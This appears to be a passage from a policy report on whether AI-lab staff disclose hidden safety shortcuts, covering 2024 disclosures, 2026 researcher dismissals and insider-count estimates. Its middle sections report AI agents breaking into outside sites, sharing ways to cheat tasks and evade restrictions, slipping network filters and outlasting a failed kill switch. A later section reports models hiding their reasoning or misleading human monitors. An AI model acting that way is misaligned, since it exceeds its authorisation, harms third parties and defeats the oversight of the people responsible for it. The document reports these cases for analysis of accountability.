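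In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to basically rule out, for now, reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission. Anthropic accepts that such reports could in principle be right, but thinks that Claude's judgement is not yet good enough and that society has no system for handling them. Claude may still raise a concern with the people it is working for or refuse to continue. Given the error rates above, this is a sensible policy for an assistant that reads millions of people's documents. Its drawback inside a laboratory is that the person who hears the concern may be the one who cancelled the test.

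A laboratory could instead give its agents a reporting channel that someone independent reads, such as a board member or an outside evaluator. A person could then check the records before accusing anyone, and nothing confidential would need to leave the building. The DeepMind researchers recommend monitored channels for a related reason. They argue that depriving agents of legitimate ways to communicate only encourages them to create hidden ones, according to The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*

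Such a channel would need enough people to read the reports. Anthropic's existing monitoring for agent misbehaviour flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sends about 50 to humans, according to Mint. If agents raised concerns about managers in similar numbers, the channel's effectiveness would depend almost entirely on how the company chose which ones a person saw. A regulator could check this in the way Soltes tested hotlines, by placing fictional records of a missing test where the agents will read them and seeing whether a report reaches anyone who can act.

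## What AI company staff have disclosed since 2024

A few current and former staff of AI companies have revealed facts about safety that outsiders had no way of knowing. Many more have warned publicly about dangers that their employers already admit, which can take courage but doesn't reveal a secret. Only disclosures of hidden facts can show how long a safety shortcut stays secret, and the number of insiders is unknown for almost all of them.

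### Four disclosures from 2024

Between May and July 2024, the public learned of four things that OpenAI or its partner Microsoft had not told it.

| What outsiders didn't know | Insiders | Time hidden | Who revealed it | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 in India without a safety board's approval | Unknown | About 18 months | Daniel Kokotajlo, to The New York Times | He had already resigned from OpenAI |
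| A hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system | Probably several hundred | About 15 months | Two unnamed people, to The New York Times | Unknown |
| OpenAI gave a safety team less computing power than the team expected from a public promise | Unknown | Up to 10 months | Jan Leike, who co-led the team, on social media | He had just resigned |
| OpenAI rushed the safety tests of its model GPT-4o | Unknown | About 2 months | Unnamed people, to The Washington Post | Unknown |

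Microsoft's test in India most closely resembles the missing test. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint board that was supposed to approve new models before release. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, said he had heard from colleagues that Microsoft tried out GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022 without asking the board. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that they had used an early version and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. If Microsoft had kept to its denial, outsiders would have had to decide whether to believe a large company or Kokotajlo's secondhand account.

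The break-in is the only one of the four with a rough insider count. OpenAI's executives told staff about it at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but they didn't tell the public or the FBI because they believed the hacker had taken no customer data and probably had no link to a foreign government. If 400 people learned of the break-in, they kept it out of the press for about 500 insider-years. At p = 1 per cent, the chance of it staying out of the press that long was below 1 per cent. The chance would have been even at a p of about 0.14 per cent, more than five times the highest of Grimes's three estimates, which came from the FBI case. But many of the staff may have accepted the executives' reasons and seen nothing to report, so p could be higher for a broken safety promise.

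The GPT-4o case resembles that of a laboratory that cuts a test from two weeks to two days. Staff told The Washington Post that OpenAI had squeezed the tests into a week to meet a launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but accepted that the launch had been stressful. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people, reported that testers now had days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4. It is hard to dismiss eight people as mistaken, but their accounts can't settle whether a shorter test breaks a promise that never specified how long testing would take.

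The promise of computing power was also vague. In July 2023 OpenAI said that over the next four years it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured to its Superalignment team. The team's job was to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he complained that the team had been "struggling for compute", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI could have answered that three years remained, but it closed the team that same week.

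Both people who gave their names had left the company. Transformer counted eight people known for their concern about safety who had recently left OpenAI, including two it had dismissed. Several of them, including Kokotajlo and Leike, appeared not to have signed a letter in November 2023 in which 95 per cent of staff demanded Sam Altman's return as chief executive. Not signing is weak evidence that someone would report a shortcut, but if willingness to challenge the company was concentrated in a small group, that group's departure would have made later disclosures less likely. If 5 per cent of staff would report a shortcut whatever others did, the chance that 30 insiders include at least one of them is 79 per cent. If half of those people leave, the chance falls to about 53 per cent. Those who leave can still reveal shortcuts they saw while employed, but they won't see later ones.

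### Runaway agents at OpenAI

In 2026 OpenAI's agents repeatedly did things on the internet that the company had not authorised. Escapes like these are accidents, but a company can take a shortcut by not reporting them. The incidents became known in different ways.

| Incident | Who revealed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke into Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI then said its agents were responsible | More than a week before OpenAI realised |
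| Agents took over a German wiki from May | Outside researchers found the activity, and people familiar with the matter said OpenAI already knew | About four months after it began |
| Agents breached an Australian site for Medicare statistics | Australia's prime minister | 84 days before OpenAI told the agency that runs the site |
| Agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and accessed US government websites | OpenAI | Unclear |
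| An agent got past network filters on 20 September | OpenAI | About a week at most |

In the Hugging Face case, there may at first have been no insiders. Hundreds of agents took part, but if no employee had noticed, better contracts or legal protection could not have led to a disclosure. Anthropic was in a similar position until the incident prompted it to review its own tests. It found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. Monitoring therefore has to come first, because employees can't disclose an incident they don't know about.

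Both outsiders and insiders helped expose the German incident. NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, a republished Reuters report, reports that researchers searching the internet for stray agents found more than 15,000 edits on a wiki for programmers. The agents had used it to share ways of cheating on tasks and avoiding OpenAI's restrictions. The site's moderator had been deleting their pages since June, so at least one outsider had seen the activity months earlier. About half of the agents had names that suggested a link to OpenAI. The researchers also noticed that OpenAI employees had visited the site repeatedly after the episode, so the staff looking into it had left evidence that the company knew.

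The researchers could show what the agents had done, but they could not establish on their own how long OpenAI had known. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet. Four people said some at the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one. It also said the incident was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in its report on the break-in there.

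If 100 people at OpenAI had known for a month and two of them spoke to Reuters, p would be about 22 per cent a year, more than 100 times the estimate from the 2023 break-in. The 100 is a guess, and the two people may not have been employees. But people may find it much easier to confirm a story a reporter already has than to start one. The Volkswagen employee who told regulators the truth also spoke only after outsiders had found the discrepancy.

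The Australian delay is the easiest to measure. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that the agents had opened both public and non-public files. It also reports that on 20 September OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, but an automatic "kill switch" failed and the training run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI itself published these embarrassing details within days. Altman said the company had been slower than it would have liked because it had to analyse huge activity logs and work with the organisations affected. This may explain some of the delays, though an agency can protect its files before anyone fully understands how an agent reached them.

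It is unclear whether any of the delays broke California's 15-day reporting deadline. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring is reportable only if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Many were not public, and most were not known to have caused harm, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*. The total is weak evidence of how many shortcuts companies are hiding, because laboratories run hundreds of thousands of tests, some of them designed to provoke bad behaviour, and even a low failure rate produces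 thousands of incidents.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The newspaper later identified them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said it looked as though the company was firing whistleblowers.

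The three had been trying to keep AI models' reasoning readable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and staff can search this text for signs that a model plans to misbehave. Models with newer designs may reason for longer while writing less of it down. The three had argued inside OpenAI against designs that would make models harder to monitor. Korbak was also OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the evaluation organisation that investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

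The Wall Street Journal later described the leak investigation that led to the dismissals, in an article that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report confused, and within weeks the company began looking for the source.

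Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected that Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had helped METR analyse the Hugging Face logs, had passed on the leak. They found that some of the three had set their messages to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

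Each says that OpenAI gave a different reason:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with an outside party through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He had spoken too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and he removed company secrets from what he shared |
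| Wang | She had repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once |

On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They said they had stayed within their job mandates and were not the source for The Information's article, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Greenblatt has also denied leaking anything to reporters. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had put nothing in writing and that he believed it had really fired him for raising safety concerns.

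OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found a breach that went beyond what the letter described (statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company did not say what the breach was. A spokeswoman later told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself.

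Outsiders can't yet tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, because a company may discover a real breach of its rules and punish it more severely when the rule-breakers are its critics. To test this, an investigator would need to know how OpenAI treated other staff who used Signal for work or talked to outside researchers without asking. OpenAI could provide this information confidentially.

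Koch and two other advocates for whistleblowers argued in an opinion article for Fortune that OpenAI polices its safety staff more strictly than its own behaviour. Koch (2026) points out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI signed a White House accord that promised outside evaluation. The timing is awkward for OpenAI, but a company can welcome evaluators and still limit what staff may tell them and how. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to give METR staff access similar to its employees', yet it told its staff not to share model architectures with them, according to Hindustan Times.

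California's SB 53 might not have helped the researchers even if they had revealed a hidden danger to Greenblatt or METR. Its special protections don't cover reports to a non-profit evaluator, even though such an evaluator may understand the danger better than the Attorney General's office. The researchers could instead try to show that OpenAI dismissed them for what they said internally.

The investigation also shows why a large number of insiders may protect a source less than the number alone suggests. The number of people who knew about Astra's design is not public, but it was probably well above 24, so each would have less than a 4 per cent chance of being blamed if all were suspected equally. OpenAI's investigators instead looked at people who were in contact with a particular outsider. Safety researchers often need such contacts for their work, so they are likely to be suspected whether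 or not they leaked anything. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear is reasonable for anyone who doesn't know which conversations OpenAI would punish.

### Two earlier disputes

OpenAI had dismissed two other researchers for alleged leaks in April 2024, after an internal investigation. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* names them as Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, and reports that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared a planning document on safety with outside researchers after removing the sensitive parts. Balesni gave a very similar account of his own conduct. Aschenbrenner also said that OpenAI had warned him for sending the board a memo, written after the 2023 break-in, about the company's weak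 security.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed the executive who led its product policy team, The Wall Street Journal reported. She had objected to a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a colleague, which she denied, and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. OpenAI had already announced the adult mode, so she was objecting to a public plan. Her dismissal could still discourage colleagues from disclosing secrets, because staff who believe her account will expect that objecting could lose them their jobs.

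### Warnings and resignations

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly accused OpenAI and his own employer of "gambling with our lives". He did not reveal a skipped test or any other hidden act. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a New York Times article republished by the Irish Times, reports that colleagues recognised his views from their private conversations.

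Later the same day, an Anthropic safety researcher wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own warnings that week. This fits Granovetter's threshold model and Kuran's idea that people hide their opinions until others speak. But joining in was easier than revealing a shortcut would be, because the chief executives of both OpenAI and Anthropic had already said that AI could be extremely dangerous. Within days, they also endorsed a slower pace of development.

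Resignations like Coxon's had happened before. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic within a week of each other in February 2026 and publicly explained why. In July, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories. An engineer who signs the same letter as her chief executive risks far less than one who accuses him of breaking a promise, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to how many people would disclose a shortcut.

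The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff has aims closer to disclosure. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it two days after Coxon's resignation. It intends to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". It could help an engineer who noticed that a test was missing find colleagues willing to confirm this, though she would still have to trust the first person she told.

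Star researchers may also have less to fear than most staff. According to *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026), their employers need them to build better models, which gives them unusual influence over company policy. A researcher whom rivals would readily hire has little to lose by reporting (a low c in the volunteer's dilemma), unless she would lose shares by leaving. A contractor or junior tester might have the same evidence but far more to lose.

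An Axios report in November contained both dissent and some disclosure. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. That is an opinion, although outsiders may not have known how many employees held it. The sources also said some internal models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Outsiders could not have observed this behavior.

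The article doesn't identify the models or tests, which protects its sources but would make the claim hard for a regulator to check. Readers also can't tell how many of the two dozen confirmed the deception, or how many were employees. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. After the article appeared, Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*.

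OpenAI's dismissals evidently did not silence everyone at the two companies, since the report came nearly eight weeks later. But the report can't show whether fewer people at OpenAI were willing to talk after the dismissals than before.

### Counting the insiders

The 2023 break-in suggests that several hundred people can keep an embarrassing fact out of the press for more than a year, but it can't show whether 30 people would have kept it secret for longer. To find out, researchers would need to compare several similarly serious secrets shared by groups of different sizes, and nobody has published the necessary head counts.

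Journalists usually report how many people spoke to them, but rarely how many knew. The Financial Times' eight sources on shorter testing could have come from a group of 10 or a group of 1,000. Comparing OpenAI now with OpenAI in 2023 doesn't help much either. Its staff has grown from several hundred to several thousand, and far more of its safety problems have become public, but other changes could also explain the increase. Its agents have caused more serious incidents, journalists have paid more attention, and California has given some staff new protection.

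The 2026 incidents may also make outsiders seem better at finding secrets than they are. Agents that take over a website leave evidence on someone else's computers. Outsiders can notice when a company fails to publish something. In March 2025, they noticed that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report it had promised for its major models. But if a laboratory skips an internal test and claims to have run it, the only evidence is in its own records, where an insider or an inspector would have to find it.

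These cases, like Grimes's, include only shortcuts that were discovered. Some shortcuts may remain undiscovered only because they are recent. The four disclosures in 2024 came about 2 to 18 months after the events, so a shortcut that a laboratory took in mid-2025 could still be secret in December 2026 and come out later.

A regulator could collect better evidence by inspecting laboratories at random. For each shortcut that it found or that insiders had reported, it could ask how many staff had known and since when. It might not need many cases. If each insider independently has a 1 per cent chance (p) of leaking within a year, about 11 of 12 secrets shared by 300 people should come out in that time, compared with about 3 of 12 shared by 30. In the volunteer's dilemma with c/b = 0.5, about 6 of 12 would come out in both groups.
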